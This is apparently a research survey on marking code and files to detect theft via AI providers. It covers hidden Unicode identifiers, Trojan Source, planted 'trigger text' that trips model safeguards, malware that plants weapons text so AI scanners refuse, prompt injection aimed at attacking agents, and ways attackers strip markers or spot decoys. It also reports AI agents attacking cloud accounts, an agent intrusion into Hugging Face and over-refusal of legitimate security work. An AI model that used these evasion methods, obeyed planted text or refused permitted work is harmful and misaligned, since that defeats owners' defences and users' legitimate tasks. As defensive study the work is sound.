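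To look for false alarms, the researchers ran all four decoders on 100 unmarked documents under both schemes, and none of the 800 attempts produced a verified match. The decoder for generated text extracted a number from every document, because any sequence of words corresponds to some number, but all of these numbers failed the check. By itself, finding no false alarms in 800 attempts is compatible with a true rate as high as about 0.4 percent, which would be far too high for a provider with millions of users. The calculation from the length of the identifier is much stronger evidence that false alarms are rare.

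### A simulated ransomware attack

Raz and colleagues also tested the whole system against an attack, using a program based on their own earlier prototype, Ransomware 3.0, which the security firm ESET had identified under the name PromptLock. Ransomware encrypts a victim's files and demands money to unlock them. This program uses a language model to write its code as it runs, assess the files it finds and compose the ransom note.

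The researchers ran the program on an isolated machine with 288 files. Ten of these looked sensitive, and two carried markers. The program sent its requests to a locally hosted model through a proxy server, which read each request first to simulate a provider's intake check.

Without protection, the attack completed all seven stages in about three minutes. The proxy detected a marked file after 63 seconds when the marked files were real documents, and after 113 seconds when they were decoys. In both cases, it then refused all further requests, and the program encrypted nothing. The difference reflects how often the model had to retry its own faulty code, so it doesn't show that one type of marker works faster.

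Two marked files among 288 were enough because the program chose its targets by name. It picked ten files, and a random ten would have had only about a 7 percent chance of including a marked one. The researchers had given the decoys names such as `Dropbox_API_Token.txt`, which suggests that a decoy's name matters at least as much as its carrier.

The test had one run per setting, and the program sent the text unchanged, so the test adds nothing to the results on cleaning. The proxy also knew how the program marked the beginning and end of each document in its requests, and used these markers to extract the text before decoding. A provider would receive documents in all kinds of arrangements. Finding where a generated text begins could be difficult, and a decoder that starts in the wrong place will probably recover nothing.

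### Hiding an identifier in source code

Raz and colleagues list source code among the files they want to protect, but every file they marked in their survival tests was English prose. Prose has hundreds of spaces and letters that can change without harm, but most characters in a program matter to the compiler, which turns source code into something a computer can run.

The best evidence on where unusual characters can go comes from an attack that Boucher and Anderson describe in *Trojan Source*. They used the invisible Unicode characters that control text direction, which people need when they mix English with Hebrew or Arabic. In source code, these characters made the text appear on screen in one order while the compiler read it in another. A reviewer could then approve a program that did something different from what it appeared to do. The attack worked in all 12 programming languages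 they tried.

They put the characters in comments, which compilers ignore, and in strings, the quoted text that a program handles as data. Most languages accept almost any character in either place, so a hidden identifier could go there too. Comments are safer because changing a string changes the data, and two strings that look the same may no longer match when the program compares them.

Function names are a worse place to hide an identifier. When Boucher and Anderson put invisible characters in them, nearly all the compilers rejected the code. Look-alike letters worked in 10 of the 12 languages, but a name that contains a Cyrillic letter needs the same letter everywhere it appears. A programmer who typed the name on an English keyboard would be calling a function that doesn't exist.

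An owner would therefore have to fit most identifiers into comments, and many files may not have enough comments. The 18-byte message needs 72 spaces, so the comments would have to contain more than 70 words. With look-alike letters, the message needs roughly 400 characters. Zero-width characters need less room, and the message could fit into a line or two. A signed identifier needs 280 spaces, or about 1,500 characters with look-alike letters.

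Moving the identifier into comments also weakens the argument that cleaning the files is risky for an attacker. Raz and colleagues point out that Unicode normalisation can change what code does, so an attacker who applies it risks damaging the stolen code. An attacker can remove an identifier that is only in the comments without that risk, by deleting the comments.

The study doesn't test generated code. In principle, a model could choose the tokens of a program the same way it chooses words, but programmers often run automatic formatters, and the decoder would have to handle the reformatted code. Prose decoys are simpler, since most repositories already contain some documentation.

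### Editors and code hosts now point the characters out

Hidden characters have also become easier to notice. According to Light Blue Touchpaper's *Trojan Source* (2021), Boucher and Anderson's attack became public after a 99-day embargo that gave software makers time to prepare defences. GitHub's *Warning about bidirectional Unicode text* (2021) describes a notice on any file that contains direction controls, and Atlassian highlights them in Bitbucket, its code host. None of the New York carriers uses direction controls, so these first warnings would not have flagged its markers.

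Visual Studio Code's *November 2021 (version 1.63)* (2021) announces broader warnings than earlier ones. By default, the editor highlights uncommon invisible characters and characters that people could confuse with ASCII ones. In a folder that the user hasn't marked as trusted, it highlights all non-ASCII characters. A thief who opened stolen code with these settings would see the zero-width characters and look-alike letters at once.

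ESLint, a popular tool that checks JavaScript for mistakes, also catches the substituted spaces. Its recommended rule *no-irregular-whitespace* flags all four kinds of space that Raz and colleagues use, in both code and comments, though it ignores strings by default.

GitHub was slower to extend its warning, and began to flag hidden Unicode text in general in May 2025, partly because AI models may read a file differently from the person looking at it (GitHub, 2025). The warning still didn't cover look-alike letters. The same month, Stenberg's *detecting malicious unicode* (2025) described a test of this weakness on curl, a data transfer program whose development he leads. A contributor had replaced a letter in a proposed change with a Unicode look-alike. Neither the reviewers nor the project's automated checks caught it, according to Slashdot's *Curl Warns GitHub About 'Malicious Unicode'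 Security Issue*. GitHub told Stenberg that it was working on a fix, and the curl project now scans every file in its repository.

A look-alike letter can still get past people who aren't expecting it, but a project that has been fooled once may start searching for such letters. Its programmers also have good reason to treat any hidden character as a threat. Makari, in *The Return of the Invisible Threat*, reports a series of attacks in 2025 that hid malicious code in invisible characters. An employee who found a marker might well delete it and report an intrusion.

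Most of these finds are harmless. Boucher and Anderson had GitHub search more than a billion public changes to source code for suspicious direction controls. The search returned 7,444 results, of which 98.8 percent were false positives, many probably caused by faulty software. Visual Studio Code's *January 2022 (version 1.64)* (2022) added settings to reduce false positives from the editor's highlighting. An owner could use similar settings to hide the markers from his own staff, but storing the settings with the code would give a thief a list of the characters to look for.

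Generated prose avoids these warnings because it consists almost entirely of ordinary letters. In the study's sequences of changes, the zero-width characters and look-alike letters never made a decoy detectable when its generated layer had failed. They did make detection faster, and the zero-width characters would help if someone removed punctuation and capitals. The owner of a code repository might reasonably give up those advantages and plant generated documentation without special characters, provided that a provider is willing to run the slow decoder.

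## Planting text that makes an attacker's model refuse

*Trigger text* is a short passage that an owner plants where an attacker's model will probably read it, meant to set off the AI provider's existing safeguards. AI companies train their models to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with biological weapons, and many add separate filters that check a model's input and output. If a passage on such a subject sets off one of these safeguards, the model stops working for the attacker. This doesn't require the provider's agreement, unlike code signatures and hidden identifiers, which work only if a provider agrees to look for them.

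The main test of this idea is *Context Bombs* (2026), named after Tracebit's term for trigger text. Tracebit is a security firm that sells canaries (honeytokens such as decoy passwords), so it has a commercial interest in the result. It had already found that its canaries reliably detect AI attackers, but the warning comes late. The best models took a critical action within 14 minutes on average, and Cox (2026), in *Context bombs*, puts the defender's head start at about eight minutes. Tracebit therefore wanted a decoy that would also stop the attack.

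Defenders had planted text for attacking models before. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) traces the practice to late 2024, when three groups of researchers used *prompt injection* to make attacking models reveal themselves, sabotage their own work or stray from their task. Prompt injection is text in a file or web page that a model wrongly treats as an instruction. Developers increasingly train models to resist such instructions, but trigger text can work even on a model that ignores them, because a filter may react to the text's subject alone.

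### From a decoy secret to a refusal

An AI *agent* is a program that lets a model carry out a task in steps by running commands and reading the results. Suppose an attacker has stolen a key to a company's Amazon Web Services (AWS) account and gives it to an agent. The key gives little access, so the agent looks for keys that give more. In an example from Tracebit, an agent running on a DeepSeek model lists the passwords and keys stored in the account, finds 21 and starts reading them. One is a decoy that contains trigger text.

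The agent adds whatever it reads to its record of the session and sends the record to the provider so that the model can choose the next command. This time the record includes the trigger text among some 41,000 tokens (words or parts of words) of other material. DeepSeek's service returns an error, and the run stops.

Tracebit's system also alerts the owner to any attempt to read the decoy. The alert doesn't depend on the refusal or the provider, so it should arrive even if the model continues.

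Tracebit largely avoided text about hacking, because an agent that has reached the decoy is already hacking, and its model has evidently not refused to do so. The firm also wanted text that a company would be willing to keep in its own systems.

A passage that causes a refusal when sent alone usually fails in the middle of an attack, where it is a tiny part of the model's input. Tracebit therefore tested many candidates on agents doing routine jobs in a small simulated account, discarded most of them, and used the rest in the main experiment.

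### What happened in 152 attacks

For the main experiment, Tracebit built an AWS account with roughly 300 resources that looked like a company's working systems. Deliberate configuration mistakes opened ten attack paths. The simplest involved collecting passwords, while others let an agent run its own code or make itself an administrator.

Tracebit tested five models, running each many times. It gave the agent a key with few privileges and told it to act as a red teamer, someone who attacks a system to test it. The agent's instructions were to explore the whole account, do as much as it could without destroying anything, and be stealthy where possible. Some runs used a clean account. The others used an account that was identical except for one decoy secret containing trigger text, which Tracebit didn't tell the agents about.

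Agents completed at least one attack path in 91 percent of runs without trigger text and 15 percent of runs with it. The share of runs in which agents gained full administrator access fell from 57 to 5 percent, and the share in which they also left themselves a lasting way back in fell from 36 to 1 percent. Agents completed an average of 1.53 paths per run without trigger text and 0.16 with it, so those that succeeded despite the text rarely completed more than one.

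Text about dangerous biology stopped the two American models, while Chinese text about subjects that are politically sensitive in China worked best on the three Chinese models. The table shows the result that Tracebit highlights for each model.

| Model | Subject of the text | What the agent achieved | Clean runs | Runs with trigger text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | Biology | Full administrator access | 93% | 0% |
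| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | Biology | At least one path | 90% | 0% |
| GLM 5.2 (Zhipu AI) | Chinese politics | Full administrator access | 64% | 6% |
| DeepSeek 4 Pro (DeepSeek) | Chinese politics | At least one path | 100% | 13% |
| Kimi K2.6 (Moonshot AI) | Chinese politics | At least one path | 80% | 22% |

Gemini's zero means that it completed no path at all, while Claude's means that it never gained full administrator access, though it may have completed something easier. If the models had similar numbers of runs, the overall figure of 15 percent implies that Claude and GLM still completed some path in about 20 percent of theirs. Tracebit explains that an agent may finish one or two of the less serious paths before it finds the decoy. The serious attacks nearly always required enough exploring to find it.

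The number of runs is also small. Divided evenly, 152 runs give about 15 for each model in each account, and a model that fails all 15 could still have a true success rate as high as about 18 percent. The measured rate of zero is therefore imprecise, but the fall from 93 percent is far too large to be chance.

How much of the effect came from safeguards is harder to determine. Tracebit often combined the sensitive subject with phrases addressed to AI agents, as in prompt injection, because this improved the results. Cox reports that in the firm's earlier tests, an agent whose instructions warned of possible deception was much less likely to do the worst damage. An odd message in a password store might therefore deter some agents without causing a refusal. A third account whose decoy held an equally odd message on a harmless subject would have helped separate the two effects.

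No agent completed an attack path without setting off an alert, whether or not the trigger text stopped it. Owners may therefore find the alerts more dependable than the trigger text. But this result relies on the agents' instructions to explore everything, and an attacker who already knew which password he wanted might never open the decoy.

### Models that Tracebit didn't test

Tracebit had not tested OpenAI's models or Anthropic's Fable 5 or Mythos when it published the study. Anthropic had given the firm an exemption to use Opus for attacks, but it didn't cover Fable 5 or Mythos, and Fable's safeguards blocked the test entirely.

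Fable might also react differently to trigger text. According to *Five Things* (mattsbiodefense, 2026), its biology safeguard passes the user to a less capable model instead of ending the session. Trigger text would then leave the attacker with a weaker agent, which might still be good enough for the simpler paths.

The more serious gap concerns models whose safeguards someone has removed. The developer of an *open-weight model* publishes its parameters, so anyone can run it without a provider, and people alter such models so that they no longer refuse. Tracebit hasn't tested trigger text on these altered models or measured how well they attack. Schneier (2026), in *Prompt Injections for Defense*, points out that trigger text only works on agents that have safeguards, and expects more attackers to run models without them.

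An attacker might be able to avoid these refusals without altering the model. Tracebit says its political text worked on Chinese models accessed through Chinese providers, and the error in its example came from DeepSeek's service. If the provider's filter caused the error, the same model might have continued on the attacker's own hardware. The study doesn't compare the two setups.

A later Tracebit study, *Making attacking agents pay* (2026), doesn't test trigger text, because it leaves refusals and provider blocks out of its results. It covers 773 runs with seven models and extends the name "context bomb" to nine other kinds of trap, including a fake security report that labels real targets as decoys. The results suggest that an owner could use these traps against a model that never refuses. With all nine in place, agents reached an objective in 13 of 70 runs, compared with 70 of 71 with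 only ordinary canaries. OpenAI's Astra still succeeded in 8 of its 10 runs, although its runs took 81 minutes on average instead of 9, and Tracebit says more capable models have been harder to deceive.

### Trigger text as a product

Tracebit began selling AWS canaries that contain trigger text in the week it published the first study. Thinkst, the company behind Canarytokens.org, offers a version for decoy Word and Excel documents. When creating a document, the owner can turn on an option to insert text that Thinkst has tested on popular models, or write their own.

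Thinkst warns customers to test the feature carefully, because a provider may suspend the account of anyone whose model reads the text. An employee who asks an AI assistant to summarise a shared folder could also trigger the same safeguard by accident, and the provider may suspect him of an interest in weapons. Neither company reports how often this happens.

Tracebit suggests choosing the text according to the models a company uses. A company that relies on Claude, for instance, could plant only text that affects Chinese models, but that text wouldn't affect an attacker who uses Claude. Tracebit also argues that an agent fixing a fault will read only the password it needs, whereas an attacker's agent tends to read them all. That seems reasonable for repairs, but a company's own security agent might well read everything too.

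The text may also alarm people who find it. Both companies suggest using a simple encoding that a person is unlikely to read but most models decode without being told to. In Tracebit's early tests, the encoded text still worked in about 90 percent of cases.

Thinkst doesn't expect the feature to last. Its *Getting Agents to tell on themselves* (2026) says real attackers will almost certainly use models without safeguards. The company now also sells a decoy web server that offers to help a visiting agent and asks about its plans. Thinkst says agents fell for the decoy in all its internal tests, across open and leading commercial models, although one answered a question with an invented key. The server detects agents by getting them to reply, so it doesn't depend on the model having safeguards.

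### Malware authors use it too

Tracebit took the idea from malware. Many software teams now ask a language model to check a package for malicious code before they install it, and some attackers have begun to include text for that model to read. Sometimes the text tells the model to report the file as clean. Trigger text instead makes the model refuse to examine the file, so it produces no report. This works if the team's software treats a missing report as a sign that nothing is wrong.

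*The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away* (Cohen, 2026) describes a file from Shai-Hulud, a worm that spreads through JavaScript packages. The file began with a passage about weapons, placed so that it had no effect when the program ran, and the malicious code came after it.

UAC-0099, a Russia-aligned group, did something similar in an attack on a target in Ukraine. ESET's *GuardBreaker* (2026) describes a script that downloads another piece of malware and has an unrelated request about weapons in one of its comments. ESET infers that the group expected the target's defences to include an AI system. It doesn't name a model that refused to read the script, so the case is evidence of the group's intent but not that the comment worked.

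Cohen, a researcher at the security firm JFrog, did test whether models refused. He gave the Shai-Hulud file to several of them in the ways people normally use them:

- Claude's safeguards blocked the analysis every time, whether he used the chatbot, the programming interface or Claude Code.
- Gemini blocked it through the programming interface, but its chatbot identified the malware.
- ChatGPT, DeepSeek and a copy of Qwen running on a local machine read the whole file and reported both the planted text and the malicious code.

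The models that blocked the analysis may have been just as good at it as the others. Cohen watched some of their answers appear and saw them start to point out the suspicious code before a filter replaced the whole answer with a refusal. He concludes that the filter caused the different results. The Gemini results fit that explanation well, since the same model behaved differently depending on how he accessed it.

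An earlier test of Claude had the opposite result. In *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 read code containing several kinds of inert text, some of it about weapons, and dismissed the text as dead code or prompt injection in all seven tests. Cohen doesn't say which version of Claude he used. The wording, the model or Anthropic's filters could explain the difference, and neither test was large. Trigger text that works in one month may not work in another.

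These tests are also the closest to a trial of trigger text in an owner's own source code, because they put the text in a code file and asked a model to analyse the file. A thief who used Claude as Cohen did would probably have been refused, while one who used ChatGPT would have received the analysis. The owner wouldn't have been alerted in either case, because pasting a file into a chat window doesn't set off a decoy's alarm.

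### The same safeguard serves both sides

A provider could defeat the malware authors by making its safeguards trigger only when a user asks for help with a sensitive subject, and not when the model reads about one in a file. An analyst's model could then examine malware that contains text about weapons. But an attacker's agent could presumably also continue past a decoy about biology, because its operator hasn't asked for help with that subject either.

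The provider could instead consider the purpose of the whole session, and let the text stop an attack but not an analysis. But if it could recognise attacks that reliably, it could stop them without the text. The stated purpose wouldn't help much, because Tracebit's agents had instructions to act as red teamers, and the operators of GTG-1002 told Claude that they were doing defensive testing.

Providers have reasons to make their safeguards refuse fewer legitimate requests. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) examined 2,390 conversations from an authorised competition in defending computer systems, where every request was legitimate. Models refused 12.2 percent of requests overall, 30.5 percent of those containing words associated with attacks, such as "exploit", and 11.2 percent of equivalent requests without such words. The words were the users' own rather than planted text, but the results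 suggest that safeguards often respond to vocabulary more than to purpose. Providers that correct this for honest users may also make trigger text less effective.

This might be hard to fix. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be completely solved, because language models don't separate instructions from the material they read, according to Help Net Security's *“Context bombs” can frustrate AI-driven attacks, researchers found*. A filter that looks for forbidden subjects has a similar problem. Cohen notes that it weighs the whole input at once, so it would react to the same passage even at the end of a file.

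People who scan for malware can protect themselves without any change to the safeguards. Cohen advises them to treat a refusal as a missing result and pass the file to a person or to conventional tools. In his example, ordinary checks would have flagged the package because it claimed to contain only type definitions but ran a program during installation. In *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis*, Schneier (2026) quotes an analysis that finds conventional detection still works on such files. ESET's Juraj Janosik also argues for several layers of detection in Help Net Security's *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware* (2026), and says some of them may be cheaper and more reliable than a complex AI model.

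If most scanners worked this way, providers would have less reason to relax their safeguards, and trigger text in decoys might last longer. Attackers can also adapt by switching models or learning to recognise planted text. The owner has no control over any of this. The provider can adjust a filter without telling him, and he may not discover that his decoys have stopped working until an agent reads one and continues the attack.

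## How markers are found and removed

An attacker who has stolen a file can change it before showing it to an AI model, and he only needs to keep the parts that serve his purpose. A planted canary string is useless to him, and a function name is mostly a label, so some change should remove the marker and leave the file worth analysing. He doesn't have to find the marker first, because he can make the same change to every file he has.

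This argument holds only if the attacker suspects a marker, can spare the effort to change the file, and can do so without ruining what he wants from it. These conditions don't always hold. An employee who pastes code into a chatbot to meet a deadline doesn't suspect a marker. Someone with 100,000 stolen files may not bother to process them all. And a thief can't alter a stolen password without making it useless.

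### Whether attackers recognise decoys

Most evidence about suspicion comes from honeypots and fake credentials rather than marked code. In *Rouxii*, Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis (2026) had AI agents explore small networks and judge which services were honeypots. Two groups of agents used the same models and tools and differed only in their instructions. Agents given ordinary instructions identified 19 percent of the honeypots, while those given instructions about deception identified 97 percent and mistook the real service for a decoy 0.7 percent of the time.

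Both groups came across the telltale signs about equally often, so Cordeiro and colleagues conclude that the first group had the evidence but failed to interpret it as deception. But besides raising suspicion, the second group's instructions pointed out the known signs and gave a rule for judging them. Researchers have published the faults of these open-source honeypots. Hiding data in zero-width characters is also a public technique, so an attacker can learn about it, but he can't look up which function names a company has registered.

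Without such help, agents can waste a lot of time on decoys. *Perry* (2025) describes attacks in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a much older model than today's, sent about 90 percent of its commands to decoys. The model stole data in 2 of 10 runs without decoys and in none of the 10 runs with each of three decoy arrangements, but these numbers are too small to show much about the effect on theft.

An agent can also avoid a decoy without recognising it. For *Optional Traps*, Ghifiardi (2026) had a small model attack a test server that held both decoys and a real key, leaked by mistake. In both sessions with decoys, the model found the real key, used it to export the records, and never looked at a decoy. Ghifiardi then replaced the leaked key with a planted one, which another small model used in 19 of 20 sessions. The two tests aren't directly comparable, because the second model was told where to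 look, but they suggest that an owner should mark the files an attacker has to read instead of placing marked files beside them.

Suspecting that files contain markers can also slow an attacker down. Cordeiro and colleagues cite the Tularosa study of 130 professional red-teamers, in which those warned of possible deception made less progress and worked harder, even when they couldn't reliably identify the decoys. A thief who has only heard of markers may similarly spend time cleaning files that never had any.

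### Leaving files out

The simplest change is to submit fewer files. This removes every marker in the files the attacker leaves out, along with everything else in them.

Suppose 5 percent of a company's files have markers and the attacker chooses files at random. Each file has a 95 percent chance of being unmarked, so the chance that *n* files include at least one marked file is 1 − 0.95^n:

- With 5 files, it is 1 − 0.95^5 = 0.23, or 23 percent.
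- With 50 files, it is 1 − 0.95^50 = 0.92, or 92 percent.

The chance that an upload includes at least one marker passes 50% at 14 files. Sparse markers therefore work well for detecting someone who uploads a whole repository, but they usually miss someone who asks about one function.

Attackers don't choose files at random. The ransomware that Raz and colleagues tested chose files with valuable-looking names, and so uploaded a marked one. An owner can therefore beat the odds above by marking his most tempting files, although a careful attacker may avoid a file that looks too good. Zeltser's *Plant Honeytokens to Detect Intrusions* recommends surrounding bait with realistic content and plausible neighbours so that it doesn't stand out.

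### Normalising text

Normalisation takes almost no effort and destroys markers made of unusual characters, such as substituted spaces. It leaves function names and identifiers encoded in word choice intact.

Raz and colleagues rely on the effort of testing every file to keep their identifiers hidden, and don't claim that the identifiers would escape a statistical test designed to find them. This protects the owner less than it seems to, because an attacker can clean every file without testing any of them.

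### Renaming and stripping comments

Renaming destroys signatures based on names, and stripping comments destroys any markers in them. Hussein and Samy rely on renaming being laborious, but existing tools automate much of it. Some make code hard to read to protect it from copying (*obfuscation*), and others shorten it so that web pages load faster.

In *Disappearing Ink*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) measured how four such tools affect watermarks. A watermark is a statistical pattern that a model leaves in the code it writes so that a detector can recognise the code as machine-made. In a common design, a secret key and the previous few tokens determine a list of "green" tokens, which the model favours when choosing the next token. The detector recomputes these lists and counts the green tokens in the code.

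One study tested three watermarks on Python and JavaScript code from two models. It measured detection by AUROC, the probability that the detector gives a watermarked program a higher score than an ordinary one. A perfect detector scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5. On code from one of the models, all three watermarks could exceed 0.9 without much harm to the code. After the programs were obfuscated with four tools, 1,271 of 1,280 results were between 0.4 and 0.6, close to guessing. Three of the tools did not affect whether the programs passed their tests, and the fourth broke 0.21 percent of them.

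To explain why this happens, Zhang and colleagues also treat obfuscation as a random walk among programs that all do the same thing. Each step is a small change, such as renaming a variable, that a later step could reverse. After enough steps, the resulting program no longer depends on the starting one, much as the order of a well-shuffled pack of cards no longer depends on its original order.

The proof also assumes that no group of equivalent programs is unusually rich in green tokens. Tests on 1,620 such groups gave no reason to reject the assumption in 96 percent of cases. If the assumption holds, a detector that wrongly flags 1 percent of ordinary code will flag only about 1 percent of the obfuscated code.

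A registered name may survive edits that remove a statistical watermark. In one example in *Disappearing Ink*, the variables and layout changed, but the function's name and a piece of quoted text inside it stayed the same, so a registry containing either would still have found a match. An attacker who suspected a registry would presumably change function names as well. This is easy in a short test program but harder in a large system, where the same name may also appear in configuration files and other programs.

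A thief who only wants a model to analyse the code doesn't need it to run, but replacing a name like `check_card_limit` with `f12` removes a clue to what the function is for. Zhang and colleagues did not measure readability, so their results don't show how much worse a model would be at finding flaws in the altered code.

Watermarks that carry an identifier as well as showing that a machine wrote the code have the same weakness. *SynMark* (2026) compares five of them by *bit accuracy*, the share of hidden bits that the decoder reads correctly. Random guessing would score about 50 percent.

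| Change to the code | Weakest of the five | Strongest of the five |
|---|---|---|
| Renaming variables and functions | 58% | 78% |
| Random changes to the code's form | 52% | 64% |
| Adding code that never runs | 65% | 80% |
| Adding comments | 64% | 80% |

At 78 percent bit accuracy (more exactly, 77.6 percent), a decoder would read a whole 16-bit identifier correctly only about 1.7 percent of the time (0.776^16), assuming that errors in each bit are independent. Error-correcting codes could help because only some of the bits are corrupted, but they could not recover hidden characters that are all removed at once.

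*CLASP* (2025) reports that accuracy fell for every method it tested as the share of renamed variables rose from 25 to 100 percent. *PromptMark* (2026) has an AUROC of 0.98 before any changes to the code and holds up well when comments are removed, but it acknowledges that systematic renaming or large-scale refactoring can disrupt the mark. *SynMark* marks code as a model generates it, so an owner could use it for decoys or new code but not for existing files. *CLASP* hides its identifier by changing a program's form but not its behavior, so it could in principle mark existing files too.

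### Rewriting with a model

A model that rewrites a file can destroy names, comments, hidden characters and deliberate word choices at once. Raz and colleagues defeated every carrier they tested by paraphrasing with a model that ran on their own workstation. An attacker therefore doesn't have to show a provider the original file. He may still want to use a provider's model to analyze the code, because finding a subtle flaw usually takes a stronger model than rewording a file.

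Rewriting a program to remove markers can also remove the security flaws an attacker is looking for. The rewritten program can pass all its tests and still differ from the original in ways nobody thought to test, which is where security flaws tend to be. The attacker can check each reported flaw against the original, but he won't find out about flaws that the rewriting removed.

*CLASP* claims that its watermark can survive rewriting by GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Its decoder estimates what the code looked like before marking and reads the identifier from the differences that remain. The owner of stolen code could use the real original instead of an estimate, but the provider does the checking and wouldn't have the owner's files. A semantic canary, which is a marker carried by the meaning of the text, might also survive rewriting.

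### Splitting the work into fragments

Splitting a file destroys a marker only if the cut goes through it. The zero-width identifiers of Raz and colleagues are easy to break this way because neither half of a split file contains a complete one. A function name survives almost any cut because it is short.

Suppose an attacker divides a file into 20 pieces, and a registered name appears in three of them. If he submits all 20, the provider receives the name three times, just as it would have in the whole file. If he submits only five pieces, chosen at random, there is still a 60 percent chance that at least one contains the name. Splitting helps him more when the provider waits for several matches in one session before acting, because he can submit each piece in a new session. The provider could instead count matches across all of an account's sessions, though the attacker could then open more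 accounts.

A model that is shown only part of the code lacks context. If one file checks a card number and another relies on that check, a model that sees only one of them can't tell whether the two work together. This limitation is evidently tolerable for some purposes, since GTG-1002 ran most of an espionage campaign this way.

### Why ten markers can be worth one

Hussein and Samy advise owners to spread markers across file names, function names, settings and planted strings, so that an attacker has to make several kinds of change. The arithmetic supports this advice only if the attacker removes each marker independently of the others.

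If a file has ten markers and an attacker independently has a 0.8 probability of finding and removing each one, the probability of removing all ten is 0.8^10 = 0.11, so at least one survives 89 percent of the time. A single marker would survive 20 percent of the time.

Now suppose all ten markers are function names and the attacker uses a tool that renames every function. If the tool works 80 percent of the time, the owner has a 20 percent chance of finding a surviving marker, the same as with one name. Suppose five of the names are replaced with error messages, which the attacker removes with an independent change that also works 80 percent of the time. The chance that a marker survives rises to 1 − 0.8^2 = 36 percent. This chance depends on how many different changes the attacker has to make, so ten markers of two kinds are worth about as much as two markers, one of each kind.

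Requiring two or more independent matches before interrupting a user should reduce false positives, but it makes evasion easier. Hussein and Samy claim that it reduces the risk of evasion too. In the example with ten independent markers, however, at least two survive only 62 percent of the time, compared with 89 percent for at least one. An owner can avoid most of this loss in detection by having the registry record the first match and requiring two only for blocking.

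### What a refusal gives away

A visible refusal can confirm an attacker's suspicion that a file is marked. If a service analyses nine of his files and refuses the tenth, he has good reason to think that something in the tenth is different, and he can leave that file out or change it until the service accepts it. Users can't query the registry directly, but they can learn much the same thing by submitting files to a provider that visibly refuses marked ones.

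A refusal that gives no reason leaves an attacker unsure whether a marker caused it, because models refuse requests for many other reasons. The Husn prototype's message names the owner, which removes that doubt.

An attacker learns from each refused attempt, but the attempt can also alert the owner. A silent alert would warn the owner without revealing anything to the attacker.

Attackers don't always learn from being blocked. In another of Ghifiardi's tests, the server cut off three agents as soon as they used a planted key. The agents sent 58 more requests in total, all of which failed, and some tried the same key again minutes later. These were small models, and a stronger one might have inferred that the key was a trap.

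### What antivirus makers did

Antivirus makers faced a similar problem. Their early programs searched files for signatures, short sequences of bytes taken from known viruses. Around 1990, virus writers began to encrypt most of the virus with a different key in each copy and to vary the small piece of code that decrypted it, so no fixed sequence appeared in every copy. Later viruses rewrote their entire code as they spread.

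Antivirus makers kept using signatures, which are fast and still catch old or carelessly written malware, but they added other methods. One was to run a suspicious program in a simulated computer until it decrypted itself, and then search the decrypted code. Another was to watch for harmful behavior, such as altering other programs or encrypting many documents at once, because a virus must eventually do something harmful however often it changes its appearance.

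Antivirus makers collect new variants from infected computers and write signatures for them, but an owner of marked code never sees a thief's altered copy unless some marker in it still works. Owners do have one advantage over antivirus makers, because virus writers can buy antivirus software and test their work on it in private. A thief can't do that with a closed registry, as long as the responses to his uploads don't reveal the matches.

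Providers can also watch behaviour, as Anthropic did when it detected GTG-1002 by its sustained activity. Experiments with honeypots suggest that behaviour is harder to disguise than a label. *Say Shibboleth* describes decoy services that require a visiting agent to name its model and write short texts before it gets what it is looking for. The system used this evidence to pick the right model out of 15 about 90 percent of the time. When the researchers told agents to give a false name, the names became unreliable, but the agents' writing style still helped to identify them.

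Attackers have also learned to detect honeypots. *SoK* (2025), a survey of honeypots and language models, dates the first documented case to 2004, when spammers who hid behind other people's servers used a program to test which ones were traps. Krawetz, who discovered this, pointed out that the program's tests could themselves be detected, and predicted a game of cat and mouse.

### Fifty-three stolen keys, and who gets caught

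Some attackers worry little about decoys. In *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys* (2026), the security researcher hrbrmstr describes planting fake Amazon Web Services credentials on three honeypots. Between 29 August and 3 September 2026, what looks like a single operator took 53 sets of credentials (52 elsewhere in the post). On the first day, a machine in Tokyo took 17 sets and within ten seconds began trying to use them to run an AI model. Amazon refused all 19 attempts because the credentials had no permissions.

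The operator seems to have known that decoys exist. Each run began with a request that hrbrmstr describes as a canary detector, but the script then took the credentials anyway, and the thefts continued for days after the first refusals. The detector also contained a distinctive name that helped link the runs, much as Krawetz would have predicted. It is unclear whether one person was behind the runs or several people shared the same software.

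According to hrbrmstr, a thief can't tell a planted key from a real one, so he reveals himself by using it quickly. That is probably right, though the thief may act before the owner gets the alert. Zeltser notes that alerts for the Amazon keys that Thinkst hosts can take 2 to 30 minutes.

The case is weaker evidence about marked code, because a thief has to submit a stolen credential exactly as he found it, and the obvious way to test it is to use it. The removal argument's third assumption therefore doesn't hold for credentials, but source code can still be worth analysing after it loses its comments, its names and much of its wording.

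A honeypot also misses anyone who recognises the planted files and leaves them alone. The study shows that careless attackers exist and work at scale, but it can't show what share of attackers they make up.

Many of the people an owner wants to catch are ordinary employees rather than thieves. Raz and colleagues mention Samsung employees who pasted semiconductor source code into ChatGPT several times in 2023, after which the company banned such tools. They also cite monitoring by the security firm Cyberhaven, which classified 34.8 percent of the data that employees submitted to AI tools as sensitive. These employees have no reason to remove markers from a file before submitting it, so nearly any marker that survives ordinary copying would be enough to identify them if the provider looked for it.

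A determined attacker who has the files on his own machine and plenty of time can clean every file, rename everything in it and rewrite what remains. A marker that depends on exact wording is unlikely to survive all three.

The line between the two can move quickly, because attackers can share their precautions as software. In *Rouxii*, changing the agents' instructions raised the share of honeypots they recognised from a fifth to nearly all, and anyone can copy that change. If someone built similar caution into a widely shared attack tool, its users would benefit without having to suspect anything themselves.

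## Markers built from meaning and program structure

A thief can clean, rename and rewrite a stolen file, but he has to keep the content he wants to analyse. If the marker were part of that content, he couldn't remove it without spoiling the file for himself. A text's meaning or a program's structure might serve as such a marker. Semantic canaries are based on the idea of using meaning this way.

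### Tracing an agent to its owner

The fullest test of semantic canaries, *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026), deals with live agents instead of stolen code. It examines how the victim of a harmful AI agent could find out who runs it. The victim can see what the agent does but not which account it uses, while the provider has the account's logs but doesn't know which of its many sessions did the harm. When an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, both companies noticed something wrong but identified the source only when their separate investigations connected.

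The proposed protocol relies on an authority, such as a police force or a platform's abuse team, and has four steps:

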